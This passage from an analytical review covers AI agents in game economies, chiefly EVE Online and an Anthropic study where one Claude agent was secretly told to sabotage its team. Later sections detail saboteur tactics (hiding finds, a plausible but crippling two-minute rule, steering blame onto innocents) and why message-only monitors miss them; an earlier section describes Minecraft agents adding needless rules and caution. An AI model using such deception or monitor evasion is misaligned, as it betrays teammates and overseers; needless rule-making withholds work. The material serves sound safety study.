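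Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. They then trained a new agent to work as well as possible with all 96 saved versions. The saved versions no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. They had different habits because of their different starts, and the early versions were clumsy.

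Including the clumsy early versions as partners made a large difference in Overcooked, the cooking game from the earlier studies of human–AI teamwork. The new agent and a program that imitated human play together delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game, compared with 4.7 when the researchers left out the early versions. With a completely untrained partner, leaving them out reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0.

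Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred the new agent as a partner. In kitchens with two cooking pots, people and the new agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

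One weakness of the comparison with imitation is that the researchers had only five recorded games per kitchen and set aside half of the data for a separate test model. More data might have narrowed the gap. Overcooked is also purely cooperative, so no partner has a reason to lie. A similar method for markets would need partners that cheat, bluff and hold grudges, and random starts may not produce them. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large set of partners.

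### Language models in a game economy

Language models learn human conventions from their training text, so they do not have to invent their own, but they can still do badly with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that applied the Melting Pot approach to language models. Agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, or agreed on a pub to visit with friends. All 25 teams had to use Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the harness.

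The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Having to persuade, having to negotiate and having to discourage antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so they had probably tailored them too closely to those scenarios. The model was small even at the time, and current models may do much better.

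Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, used language models to simulate the economy of an online game. Such games have their own markets, and their operators would like to know how a change in the rules will affect prices before they make it. In the simulation, players collect materials, trade, buy tokens with real-world currency and spend resources to become stronger. Each simulated player, called an MMOAgent, has five parts:

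- The profile describes the kind of player the agent should imitate. The researchers sorted a week of records from 16,294 real players into groups, and GPT-4 wrote a description of each, such as a casual gamer who spends little time or money.
- The perception module turns the state of the game into text, including the agent's possessions, nearby resources, auction prices and messages.
- The reasoning module chooses the next action, and from time to time it reviews recent events and sets a new strategy.
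- The memory keeps the ten most recent steps, as well as older ones that led to a gain. Older memories fade over time.
- The action module carries out choices such as "collect the nearest resource" and explains why if one fails.

Agents could also bargain directly. They posted offers in a public chat and then haggled in private, using auction prices as arguments.

Xu and colleagues ran a market of 30 GPT-3.5 agents for 200 steps. The number of buy orders minus the number of sell orders in the auction had a correlation of 0.67 with the price, so this gap accounts for about 45% of the variation in price. Materials cost an average of 6.46 tokens in direct deals and 6.86 in the auction. Agents with big-spending profiles bought tokens, while thrifty ones gathered resources and traded. When resources were scarce, agents spent more real-world currency and became more unequal.

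These patterns are all plausible, but the test was whether prices followed supply and demand, not whether they matched prices in the real game. Supply and demand is also easy for a language model to apply. In one example from the paper, the agent's description of the auction listed 13 buy orders, no materials for sale and the average price of past deals. A model trained on any economics text would infer that this is a good time to ask for a higher price.

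The researchers also had GPT-4 rate how well the agents' actions fitted their profiles. Average ratings ranged from 3.75 to 3.89 out of 5, and human raters who checked a fifth of the cases agreed with GPT-4 95% of the time. But the ratings measure how well the agents followed GPT-4's descriptions of players, not how closely they behaved like the actual players.

### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera describes large groups of agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, build and survive attacks by monsters at night. Altera reports that the agents took on specialised roles, changed their collective rules and spread a religion. However, Üren (2025) writes in *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu* that some groups got stuck in endless exchanges of politeness, and that the company had to add mechanisms to break these loops.

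Y Combinator Labs' *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a newer trial, run with the company Olam Labs and published in October 2026. Fifty agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had three hours to "build a thriving civilization". They could message each other and share files, and the researchers assigned no leader or roles.

In the first 90 seconds, the agents cut down almost every tree within reach. Ada, whose name came first in the directory, became their leader. According to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to her. She wrote a settlement plan, and other agents began asking for her approval.

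Then night fell, and 22 agents died before the 20th minute. They returned to life at once and lost only what they were carrying, but they still became much more cautious. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop distant scouting and optional building, and to wait in lit, closed shelters until someone gave them a short task.

The colony then spent much of its effort on sharing out scarce food. An agent called Ines kept a ledger of who was hungry and approved withdrawals from the chests, even for a single cooked fish. When Ada tossed a roast chicken to a hungry agent, another agent picked it up and ate it. After a review, the colony required rations to go into chests labelled with the recipient's name. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one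 piece of bone meal and one wheat plant.

The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 118 each, and 34 agents died. The colony had written rules, permits and appointed officials, but it never thrived. The researchers said the behaviour resembled what they had seen in agents that write software.

This resembles a human bureaucracy, but some of the causes were probably not human. Fifty copies of one model read the same directory and nearly all wrote to the first name on it, whereas fifty people would probably have varied more. The agents were also surprisingly cautious, given that death had little consequence for them. There was only one run, with one model, so it is unclear whether shuffling the directory would have changed who led, or whether other models would have built more.

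### From resemblance to prediction

A simulated economy may be useful even if its participants are not much like people. If there is too little food for 50 colonists, they have to ration it or some will go hungry, whether they are people or AI agents. Some results from simulations have held up with people. In Overcooked, the agents trained by fictitious co-play did best with both artificial and human partners. The tax schedules in the AI Economist ranked in a broadly similar order with people as with agents, even though the people behaved quite differently.

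Both examples involve comparing options, which is easier than predicting what will happen. A simulation may correctly show that one tax is better than another and still be far off about how much people will work or earn. Zheng and colleagues had to adjust the income thresholds for this reason.

The main objection is that two economies can look alike for different reasons and then respond differently when something changes. The Minecraft colony's original run would look the same whether the agents stayed in their shelters because they were hungry or because the model is overly cautious after a setback. If someone doubled the food, hungry agents would go back to building, but overly cautious ones might stay inside and only add entries to their ledger.

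The choice of model can also change the result greatly. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies that ran on different models for up to 15 days. In the society run by Claude, 98% of votes approved the proposals. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed two, but their society lasted only seven days because they neglected their own survival. These societies cannot all be good models of the same human society, and the simulations alone cannot show which is closest.

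A better test would be to predict the effect of a change before making it. A game company could simulate a planned change to the supply of a resource, record the predicted prices, and then make the change in the real game. The simulation would be useful if its predictions were closer to the real prices than a simple forecast, such as one that assumes prices will stay the same. Without such a test, a simulated market that looks realistic is weak evidence about how a human market behaves. This applies to MMOAgent's auction, an offline copy of EVE Online and simulations of competing sellers.

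## EVE Online as a research environment

EVE Online is an online space game whose players have run a continuous economy since 2003. It offers researchers a large society of real people, with markets, wars and grudges that last for years. In May 2026 its developer, Fenris Creations, announced that Google DeepMind would test AI agents on an offline copy of the game.

### An economy run by its players

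EVE attracts between 200,000 and 300,000 players a month, according to *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions* (Tom's Hardware). They all share one galaxy with thousands of star systems, apart from those on a separate server in China. Players mine ore, refine it into minerals, build ships and carry goods to wherever they sell best. They also destroy one another's ships. The owners have to buy new ones, so a war raises demand for minerals even in peaceful regions.

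Most trade goes through order books, which are lists of open offers to buy and sell. Suppose the lowest offer to sell a mineral is 6 ISK (the game's currency) per unit and the highest offer to buy it is 5. A miner can sell immediately for 5, or post an offer at 5.9 and hope that a buyer accepts it before another seller offers 5.8.

Each region has its own prices, and goods stay where they are until somebody hauls them. If a ship costs 500,000 ISK in one region and 650,000 near a war, a trader who delivers 100 of them earns 15 million ISK before fees. Pirates may destroy the whole cargo on the way.

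Players form corporations, which pool money and ships, and corporations form alliances, which claim territory. The head of a corporation appoints directors, who can use much of its shared property. The game's software completes market trades automatically, but it doesn't make anyone repay a loan or defend an ally. Tom's Hardware notes that some players succeed through politics, deceit and scams. Promises therefore depend on reputation, as they do in Diplomacy. Unlike a game of Diplomacy, EVE doesn't end, so a betrayed ally can take revenge years later.

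### One defector and 7,548 combatants

Band of Brothers was one of the strongest alliances in EVE until February 2009, when one of its directors defected to a rival, GoonSwarm. Directors had the power to close the alliance, and the defector did so, also taking money and ships. GoonSwarm then registered the name Band of Brothers so that the members could not reclaim it. Because the territory had belonged to the alliance, the members' claims lapsed when it closed, and the defences that relied on those claims stopped working. Within months the members had lost their home region.

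The battle of B-R5RB, a star system, began in January 2014 after an alliance missed a routine payment for control of the system, which left it open to capture. Both sides called in their allies, and the fighting lasted 21 hours. The studio counted 7,548 participants and 75 destroyed Titans, the largest ships in the game. The losses came to about 11 trillion ISK, the in-game currency, or roughly $300,000 based on the price of game time, which players could buy with real money and exchange for ISK.

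Such coordination doesn't always require expensive ships. Kotaku Australia describes an attack on a station that two costly battleship fleets had already failed to destroy. The next commander gathered hundreds of pilots in Punishers, beginner's ships that each cost less than the ammunition the battleships had used.

These episodes also suggest how an agent could damage an organisation. An agent with a director's permissions could disband an alliance by mistake or because an enemy sent it a persuasive message, and an agent responsible for paying bills could start a war by missing a payment.

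### Why the game forbids bots

EVE's user agreement forbids bots, which are programs that play automatically. The official forum thread *Team Security* explains that automation is much faster than human input, like a chess program that wins in half a minute when a person needs two minutes. The rule applies whatever the bot's ship is doing.

A bot that mines all day adds to the supply of minerals. Suppose human miners sell 1,000 units a day at 10 ISK each, bots add another 500, and buyers will take all 1,500 only if the price falls to 7 ISK. A person who mines 20 units a day then earns 140 ISK instead of 200, although shipbuilders pay less for materials.

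By contrast, bots that hunt computer-controlled pirates tend to raise prices. The game pays bounties for these pirates in newly created currency, so the bots add money without adding goods. The size of both effects depends on how many bots escape detection, which nobody can count directly.

Bots also damage trust between people. A player in the *Team Security* thread writes that some alliances have such a reputation for bots that others attack them on social media whenever they can. Another post calls the number of suspended accounts "kinda huge" but adds that relatively few belonged to active members of the community. Fraudsters, for example, open accounts only to move stolen goods to buyers.

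Under these rules, an AI agent on the live server would count as a bot even if it traded fairly. The studio would have to make an exception for it and decide how much an agent that can play around the clock may mine or trade.

### The agreement with Google DeepMind

Fenris Creations was called CCP Games until 6 May 2026, when it announced its new name and its independence from its South Korean owner, Pearl Abyss. Fenris Creations (2026) said that the buyout was worth $120 million, that Google had taken a minority stake, and that DeepMind would become a research partner. The chief executive, Hilmar Veigar Pétursson, described Google's investment as "in the millions" of dollars, according to Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online*.

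Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, explain why DeepMind is interested. They name four capabilities that they consider essential for advanced AI and that EVE demands:

- Continual learning means acquiring new skills without losing old ones. An agent that has learned to trade in peacetime should be able to learn to supply a war, and still know how to trade when the war ends.
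- Memory means storing and retrieving knowledge over periods far longer than a model's context window, the amount of material it can take in at once. An ally may expect an agent to return a favour from last year.
- Long-horizon planning means reasoning over weeks, months or years. An alliance that wants a Titan must gather materials and protect its shipyard long before the ship can fight.
- Multi-agent dynamics covers cooperation, competition, negotiation and trade among many participants, including behaviour that nobody planned.

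DeepMind's earlier game-playing agent, SIMA 2, has some of the necessary skills. It follows instructions in ordinary language and plays by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's code, so developers don't have to alter a game for it. It runs on Google's Gemini models and plays games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim.

SIMA 2's short memory is a serious limitation, however. DeepMind says the agent uses a limited context window so that it can respond quickly (Scarr, 2026, *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*). Such an agent might be good at mining asteroids but fail to recognise a trader who cheated it last month.

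DeepMind plans to begin with an offline copy of EVE Online on a local server. The research would then move to EVE Frontier, a survival game set in the same fictional universe, where people and agents would share a world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself, or into the shooter EVE Vanguard, only once their capabilities were mature. In an interview with Garratt (2026), in *For all humanity*, Pétursson says a practical reason for starting offline is that the AI has to learn the basics of EVE first, which takes even people a while.

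### EVE Frontier as a shared world

In August 2026, Fenris Creations (2026) also announced its own plans to study autonomous agents in EVE Frontier "alongside real people, with real consequences". It hired Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir, a former Icelandic minister of justice and later of science, to find partners. She has begun talks with other leading AI laboratories, academic researchers, AI safety institutes and regulators, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Former Icelandic minister joins Fenris Creations to lead AI partnerships*. She argues that policymakers badly need evidence of how these systems behave.

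Frontier takes a different approach to automation from EVE Online, which bans it. BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier's game director is thinking about AI agents* reports that the director regards detecting and punishing bots as an endless arms race and would rather design the game so that automation faces the same constraints as people. Every action uses energy and resources, and a ship's scanners give imperfect information, so an agent has to take risks to find out what is happening. To discourage people from playing several accounts at once, the studio has made piloting so demanding that a player can attend to only one ship.

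Fuel costs would limit both agents and people, but the demand on attention would probably limit only people, because an operator can run another copy of an agent for each extra ship. Agents also don't get bored with dull work. People may therefore be at a disadvantage even if the game's rules are the same for everyone, and the studio may need to limit how many agents one operator can run.

Frontier is also more directly connected to real money than EVE Online is. Pétursson compares EVE Online to Iceland under the currency controls of the 1980s, and the studio has spent decades dealing with black-market sales of the game's currency. Frontier has an open economy that uses a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that lets players own their assets outside the studio's central server. This increases its permeability, the degree to which events in an agent economy pass into the human economy or vice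 versa. For example, an agent that crashed a market in Frontier could cost people real money.

Fenris contrasts its worlds with short simulations that end and reset, and says that in EVE "debts stay owed". This fairly describes EVE Online, but EVE Frontier has reset repeatedly during development. CCP Games' *EVE Frontier Enters Cycle 4* (2025) announced a "full Frontier reset" for December 2025, and games.ch's *EVE Frontier* reports another for 25 June 2026. Players may remember a traitor after a reset, but the stolen ships are gone. If the resets continue, researchers will not be able to follow a debt or a fortune there over several years.

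Frontier's development team has also shrunk. In May 2026, Pétursson told players that independence would bring no layoffs. In early November, the studio cut nine full-time jobs from the team, according to The Nosy Gamer's *Nine Employees Laid Off The EVE Frontier Development Team* (2026). That was about 13% of the team, which had 68 people in May according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *EVE Frontier’s visceral, deadly, endless ambition* (2026).

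On 30 November, Fenris laid off more staff in Reykjavik and proposed cuts in London. *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season* (Kaser, 2026) cites a discussion in which a community manager said the layoffs mainly affected Frontier and Vanguard. In response to the earlier criticism, Fenris said its May statement had reflected its plans at the time. According to Cutscene's *Le studio d'EVE Online réduit ses équipes à Reykjavik* (2026), Fenris still intends to open Frontier to a public test and then release it in full, and its 2027 plans for all three games are unchanged.

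The programme has so far produced more plans than evidence. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* describes a trial in which AI pilots flew a 320 km race. A race is a reasonable test of piloting, but it involves no trade, alliances or debts. Moufarek and Bolton's August 2026 post reports no results from EVE, though Pétursson told Garratt he expected the collaboration to lead to papers. Anthropic, a competitor of DeepMind, has tested its model Claude in EVE, at market trading and in a team with a hidden saboteur.

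### Objections and replies

Players' reaction to the May announcement was mixed but largely optimistic, according to 80 Level's *EVE Online Studio Goes Indie in New Era Rebrand*. Much of the optimism concerned the studio's independence, and some players remained wary of AI. In a letter to players, *A New Era* (2026), Hilmar Veigar Pétursson addressed the most immediate worry by promising that the initial research would use offline versions of EVE with no connection to Tranquility, the live server.

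That promise covers interference with the game, but not the use of players' records. Engadget asked what players would get from the partnership "besides having their actions tracked and catalogued by researchers". The companies say the research will lead to new kinds of gameplay, an answer Engadget called "incredibly vague". It is also unclear how much the research depends on such records. Engadget and Tom's Hardware both report that DeepMind will study player behaviour, while Fenris announced only that DeepMind would test and evaluate models on the offline version.

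A reader of Tom's Hardware objected that people are greedier and more malicious in games than in real life, and asked whether DeepMind was trying to create a malicious AI. Scams are part of EVE, so an agent rewarded only for wealth might well learn to run them. But researchers can reward honesty as well as profit, and an agent that never encounters scams will not learn to resist them. The difference between how people behave in games and in real life is also a reason for caution about the results, since a player who robs a corporation in EVE may be honest at work.

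Pétursson has also suggested that AI could make EVE more popular, as he believes it did for chess and Go. *Highlights From EVE Fanfest 2026 Keynote* (The Nosy Gamer, 2026) questions this. Go players can learn from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, without having to play against it, but if agents entered EVE Online, everyone who used the market would have to compete with them.

The partnership has already reached live players through Aura Guidance, a help chatbot for beginners. The studio introduced it in February 2026 after analysing 5.8 million messages from the beginners' help channel. PC Gamer's *EVE Online rolls out 'AI-powered assistance feature' for new players* reports that the messages contained 706,000 genuine questions, and that the most common one appeared only 176 times. A short list of answers to common questions would therefore have helped few players. The studio planned to give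 the chatbot to a random half of new players, compare how many in each group kept playing, and end the project if the chatbot didn't help.

PCGamesN's *Eve Online's new in-game chatbot "is not generative AI"* favours asking strangers for advice over asking the chatbot, Aura, because helping newcomers is part of what makes an online world a community. The studio replied that Aura is optional and complements human help, and that players should still ask each other about fleets or market strategy. It also insisted that Aura "is not generative AI", although Moufarek and Bolton write that it uses Gemini, a generative model. Both statements could be true if Gemini only helps to find or prepare answers from a fixed collection. Even so, players who dislike generative AI could reasonably feel misled.

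### What is left when the people are gone

An offline copy can keep EVE's map, production chains and rules, but it has no human players. Their absence may not matter much for some of DeepMind's aims. Researchers can test whether an agent remembers where it stored its minerals or can plan how to build a Titan. They can also change the rules halfway through and see whether the agent adapts without forgetting what it knew.

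Negotiation and betrayal are much harder to reproduce. In an offline copy of EVE from early 2009, an agent could discover that a director can close an alliance, but not how to persuade the Band of Brothers director to defect. That depended on what the director thought of old friends and enemies.

Researchers could fill the empty places with artificial players, including programs trained on records of real ones. Such records would be most useful for common events. A program could probably learn from them how people price minerals, but not when a director will change sides. Cicero's developers could draw on many separate games that all began from the same position, whereas EVE has one continuous history. That history contains an enormous number of trades and fights but very few events like the fall of Band of Brothers, each of which followed from years of earlier events.

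The offline copy has one scientific advantage over the live game, because researchers can save it and run the same situation again. They could let an agent break a promise in one run and keep it in another, then compare what happens over the following months. The value of the comparison depends on how closely the stand-ins behave like human players. If they forgive too easily, breaking the promise will look more profitable than it would be among people.

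EVE Frontier would bring back human players who can respond to the agents, but they may treat a machine differently from a person. When Wongkamjan and colleagues told Diplomacy players to expect a bot, the players lied to Cicero more often than to one another. Players may cheat Fenris's agents for fun if the agents are labelled. Hiding which players are agents may lead to more natural behaviour, but people would then be risking their time and possibly their money in an experiment without knowing it.

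DeepMind and Fenris could measure how much the absence of human players matters by running the same agent offline and in the live game. Frontier has different rules from EVE Online, so they would need an offline copy of each. They would record the agent's offline earnings and how often its partners broke their promises before it entered the live game. If it earned 10 million units of currency a week offline but only 2 million among people, most of its apparent skill would have come from playing against opponents who were too easy.

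## Claude in EVE: market trading and a team with a hidden saboteur

Project EVE, Anthropic's study of Claude in the two EVE games, came out by early November 2026 and has two parts. In the first, single agents traded in a simulated version of EVE Online's market. In the second, teams of four agents worked towards building a warship in EVE Frontier, and the researchers later gave one member secret instructions to make the mission fail. The traders faced recorded orders from human players, and the teams consisted only of Claude agents, so neither part tested how people respond to an agent.

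### Trading with 3 billion ISK

The researchers used a replayed market so that agents could trade without affecting real players. Each agent started with 3 billion ISK and chose what to buy and when to sell. According to Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*, Claude Fable 5 averaged a 43% return, or about 1.29 billion ISK, over nine simulated two-week periods. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, averaged about 4%, or 120 million ISK. With only nine periods, a single one could strongly affect the average. For example, eight periods at 30% and one at 147% would also average 43%.

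In runs of about six months, the newest models' capital grew much more, partly because of compounding. A trader who earned 43% every two weeks would multiply its money about 105 times in half a year, turning 3 billion ISK into more than 300 billion. But the best opportunities would run out long before then. If only 200 players a week want a certain ship part, a richer trader still can't sell more than 200 a week. So a two-week return is a poor guide to what the same agent could earn with a hundred times as much money.

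### How market making earns a profit

Claude did best when it simply bought at low prices and resold at a small margin. This is close to market making, in which a trader keeps both buy and sell orders open and earns the difference between their prices. The profit comes from players who would rather trade immediately than post an offer and wait.

Fees take much of the gap. Suppose a market charges 1.5% of the price on each order and a 4% tax on sales. An agent buys a ship part for 1,000,000 ISK and sells it for 1,100,000. It pays 15,000 on the purchase order, 16,500 on the sale order and 44,000 in sales tax. That is 75,500 in total, so the agent keeps 24,500 of the 100,000 gap. In general,

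profit = S(1 − f − t) − B(1 + f)

where B is the buying price, S the selling price, f the fee on each order and t the sales tax. With these rates, an agent that buys at 1,000,000 has to sell for about 1,074,000 just to break even. A careless trader could easily lose money on a gap that looks attractive.

A profit of 24,500 ISK is about 2.4% of the 1,015,000 ISK the agent must spend. To reach 43% in two weeks through trades like this one, it would have to reinvest all its money about 15 times, or roughly once a day. To reach 4%, it would need fewer than two rounds. So the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 could come largely from how well each model kept its money in use, and would not require special skill at predicting prices.

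The main risk is that prices fall while the agent holds the goods. If it can sell the part for only 1,050,000, it receives 992,250 after the fee and tax, and loses 22,750. A market maker limits this risk by selling quickly, while a speculator accepts it and holds goods hoping their price will rise.

Claude was much weaker at speculation. When agents had to predict which products would rise in price, even the best model made a profit in only about half of the tests. This may still be slightly better than chance. With the fees in the example, a price has to rise by 7.4% before the buyer breaks even, so a trader who bought at random would probably lose money more than half the time. Overall profit also depends on the size of each gain or loss, since a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

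### Orders that cannot react

A replayed market probably overstates what a market maker would earn, because the recorded traders can't respond to the agent. Suppose a recorded player offered the ship part at 1,100,000 ISK and sold it. If the agent offers the same part at 1,099,000, the player's price stays at 1,100,000 and the simulator gives the sale to the agent. In the live game, the player might respond by asking 1,098,000. If the two kept undercutting each other by 1,000 at a time, the price would fall to 1,074,000 after 26 cuts and the agent's profit would be gone. Rivals could also outbid the agent when it tried to buy.

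The problem grows with the amount of trade. At a profit of 24,500 ISK per sale, making 1.29 billion would take almost 53,000 sales in two weeks. Buying on that scale would use up the cheap offers in a live market, but in a simple replay the next day's cheap offers appear as if the agent had bought nothing. The same goods may even enter the market twice. If the agent buys a cargo that a human trader bought in the original history, that trader's later resale is still in the records unless the simulator removes it.

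Replay can also work against an agent, because the agent can't make private deals, build a reputation with regular customers or learn from how its rivals respond. An agent that spreads its money over hundreds of products would also disturb each price less. Still, these points seem unlikely to cancel out the advantage of facing rivals who never respond.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of their profits, since they all traded under the same conditions. But a model that trades more also gains more from the lack of competition, so part of Fable 5's lead could disappear in a live market. Researchers could check this by limiting an agent's share of the recorded trade in each product, for example to 5%, and measuring how far its return drops. They could also add simulated rivals that undercut its prices. Dutchcowboys also cautions that EVE's economy differs considerably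 from real financial markets, so success there doesn't make Claude a good investment adviser.

### Four agents and a warship

For the team test in EVE Frontier, each of the four agents had its own character and ship. Together they had to gather materials, build a base, defeat enemies and finally produce a large warship. They mostly divided the work themselves, with one agent scouting, another gathering materials, and others handling production or combat.

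Several features of the game made this difficult. Some materials were scarce. Some facilities worked only for the agent that owned them, so teammates could not simply take over one another's jobs. Fights required decisions much faster than a language model can make them.

Claude dealt with the speed problem by writing helper programs that responded automatically to enemy attacks, in effect building part of its own harness. With these programs, one team completed the first major tasks within 12 hours and lost no ships. No team finished the warship, and the best team got about halfway.

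A drawback of helper programs is that they keep following their rules after the situation has changed. For example, a program that fires at every unfamiliar ship would also fire at a new ally, and the agent that wrote it might not notice in time.

How much agents gain from working together depends on how closely their tasks are connected. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum but didn't need to wait for one another. A team running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. However, about half of the flaws the team found were outside the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within that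 code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token.

The agents had more trouble when they depended on each other's work. The researchers had groups of up to 80 agents write a computer game together for 12 hours. With the two oldest models, the agents' changes often conflicted, and most never became part of the shared program. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared a good deal of work and also had a high rate of accepted changes. All the games were bad. Building a warship is more like this task than the search for flaws, because one missing component can hold up the whole team.

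### The agent with secret orders

In the next version of the EVE Frontier test, the researchers secretly told one of the four agents to stop the team from completing its mission. They told the other three that there might be a saboteur, but not which agent it was.

The saboteurs volunteered for important jobs, won their teammates' trust and then used their positions to slow the work down, rather than simply attacking ships or stealing openly. Some didn't report valuable materials they had found, and others gave deliberately bad advice. One withheld scarce materials and secretly built its own base.

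The Chinese technology channel 互联网的那点事 (2026) reports in *Anthropic让4个AI组队太空网游藏1个内鬼队友几乎没发现* that a saboteur told its team a rich ore deposit was not worth visiting. The saboteur described its approach as looking helpful while producing nothing.

One saboteur damaged its team by advising it not to use any information more than two minutes old. The rule sounds prudent because an enemy ship may well have moved after two minutes, but an ore deposit will still be there. If a scout finds ore and a miner needs five minutes to reach it, the report expires before the miner arrives, and the team has to send the scout out again. The rule made almost everything the team had learned useless and forced the other agents to keep starting over.

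The other agents regularly accepted proposals like this. They judged the advice mostly on its content and seemed to give too little weight to the possibility that a teammate was deliberately misleading them. The two-minute rule was especially hard to challenge on those grounds because it was a recommendation with a plausible reason and made no factual claim anyone could disprove.

### Suspicion and monitoring

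Teammates almost never identified the saboteur, even though they had been warned. When they did suspect someone, it was often the wrong agent. In one run, a technical fault produced contradictory information that made an innocent agent look guilty, and the real saboteur encouraged the suspicion. Slow progress wasn't much of a clue either, because a team could fall behind without any sabotage. Even the best team in the original test had got only halfway to the warship.

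Anthropic also used separate AI models as monitors, whose only job was to read the team's messages. The monitors caught 30% to 40% of the saboteurs when the researchers allowed only a low rate of false accusations. This limit matters because a monitor can catch every saboteur by accusing everyone.

Such a monitor is much less useful when saboteurs are rare. Suppose it catches 35% of saboteurs and wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents. Among 400 agents in teams like these, 100 are saboteurs. The monitor accuses 35 of them and 15 of the 300 honest agents, so 70% of its accusations are correct. In a company where only 100 of 10,000 agents are saboteurs, it still catches 35, but it also accuses 495 honest agents. Someone has to investigate all 530 accusations, and fewer than 7% of them are correct.

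The monitors could not directly see what the agents did, so a saboteur who found ore and didn't mention it would leave nothing suspicious in the conversation. A monitor that could also see each ship's position and cargo might notice that an agent had spent ten minutes at a rich deposit and reported nothing. Records of what agents do exist for games and for many kinds of office work, so a company would not have to rely on messages alone. But these records would help less against the two-minute rule, because the saboteur proposed it openly.

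### Sabotage on instruction

The saboteurs in Project EVE followed explicit instructions from the researchers. The experiment therefore measured how well Claude can sabotage a team and how well other agents notice. It provides no evidence that Claude would betray a team on its own initiative. Claude may also deceive more readily in a game than in a real workplace.

Other experiments are more informative about deception that nobody requested. Cicero misled its Diplomacy partners even though its developers had tried to make it honest, and in Anthropic's August study, agents with conflicting tasks began sabotaging each other without being told to.

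Instructed sabotage is still a realistic danger. If several companies each supply an agent to a joint project, one company could tell its agent to delay the others. An outsider could also hide instructions to an agent in a message or document. In either case, the other agents would have a hidden saboteur on their team, much as the three honest agents in EVE Frontier did.

### Learning which scout lies

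The August study tested a simpler kind of deception, in which one source makes false statements that an agent can check against other sources. A "listener" agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts, not AI agents. The reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. Unlike the teammates in EVE Frontier, the listener had no warning that any source might be unreliable.

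The overlap made it possible to find the liar. Suppose two scouts report traffic moving at 60 kilometres an hour on the north road, and a third reports 20. The third is probably wrong. If the third scout is later the only one to report on the south road, a careful listener will give that report little weight.

Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies. One trusted every report, and the other had perfect knowledge of who was lying. A model's score was the share of the gap between them that it closed:

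(model − trusting strategy) / (perfect strategy − trusting strategy)

For example, if the trusting strategy gets 60% of decisions right, the perfect strategy 90% and the model 75%, the model has closed half the gap. Newer models closed more of the gap. In the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the bad scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

So newer models can learn to discount a liar without being warned, yet the agents in EVE Frontier almost never found the saboteur even when warned. The most likely explanation is that the saboteur's deception was harder to detect. The scout's lies eventually contradicted honest reports, whereas a saboteur that keeps quiet about a deposit or proposes a bad rule contradicts nobody. The saboteur could also turn suspicion on someone else, which the scripted scout could not do. The measures differ too, since a listener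 only has to rely less on a bad source, while a team has to name the culprit.

Anthropic's August study concludes that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but don't act on this unless prompted. The later results from EVE Frontier suggest that a general warning isn't enough. A specific procedure might work better, such as having a second agent inspect every deposit that a scout calls worthless.

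### When the lone dissenter is right

An agent can also be too reluctant to believe a single source. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can reach the right answer only by pooling what its members know separately. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties.

Suppose four agents are choosing between Ann and Ben. All of them know the same three points in Ben's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ann's favour. If the points are equally important, Ben looks better to each agent, but the group should choose Ann because together they know four points for her and only three for Ben. The group will choose her only if each agent mentions the point that it alone knows and the others take it seriously.

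Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better of two options in about 85% of cases. Groups running other models did so in only 17% to 36% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups did worse than chance because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer and the private facts changed too few agents' minds. Human groups have a similar weakness, because they tend to discuss mostly what everyone already knows.

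Anthropic argues that simply making agents more sceptical would not solve both problems. If the agents in EVE Frontier had ignored every report that only one teammate made, a saboteur could not have misled them, but they would also have ignored an honest scout that was the first to find ore. Agents need to trust some sources more than others, and people have institutions that help with this. Courts discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but still protect a lone witness. In markets, traders who get a reputation for cheating lose business, whereas agents usually start with no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them.

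Tracking whose reports were correct would help against a scout that lies at a steady rate, but it would help less against an agent that behaves well until betrayal benefits it, like the contract-breaking Diplomacy agents that Kramár and colleagues tuned. The EVE saboteurs volunteered for useful jobs, which a reputation system might have rewarded.

### Many copies, one mistake

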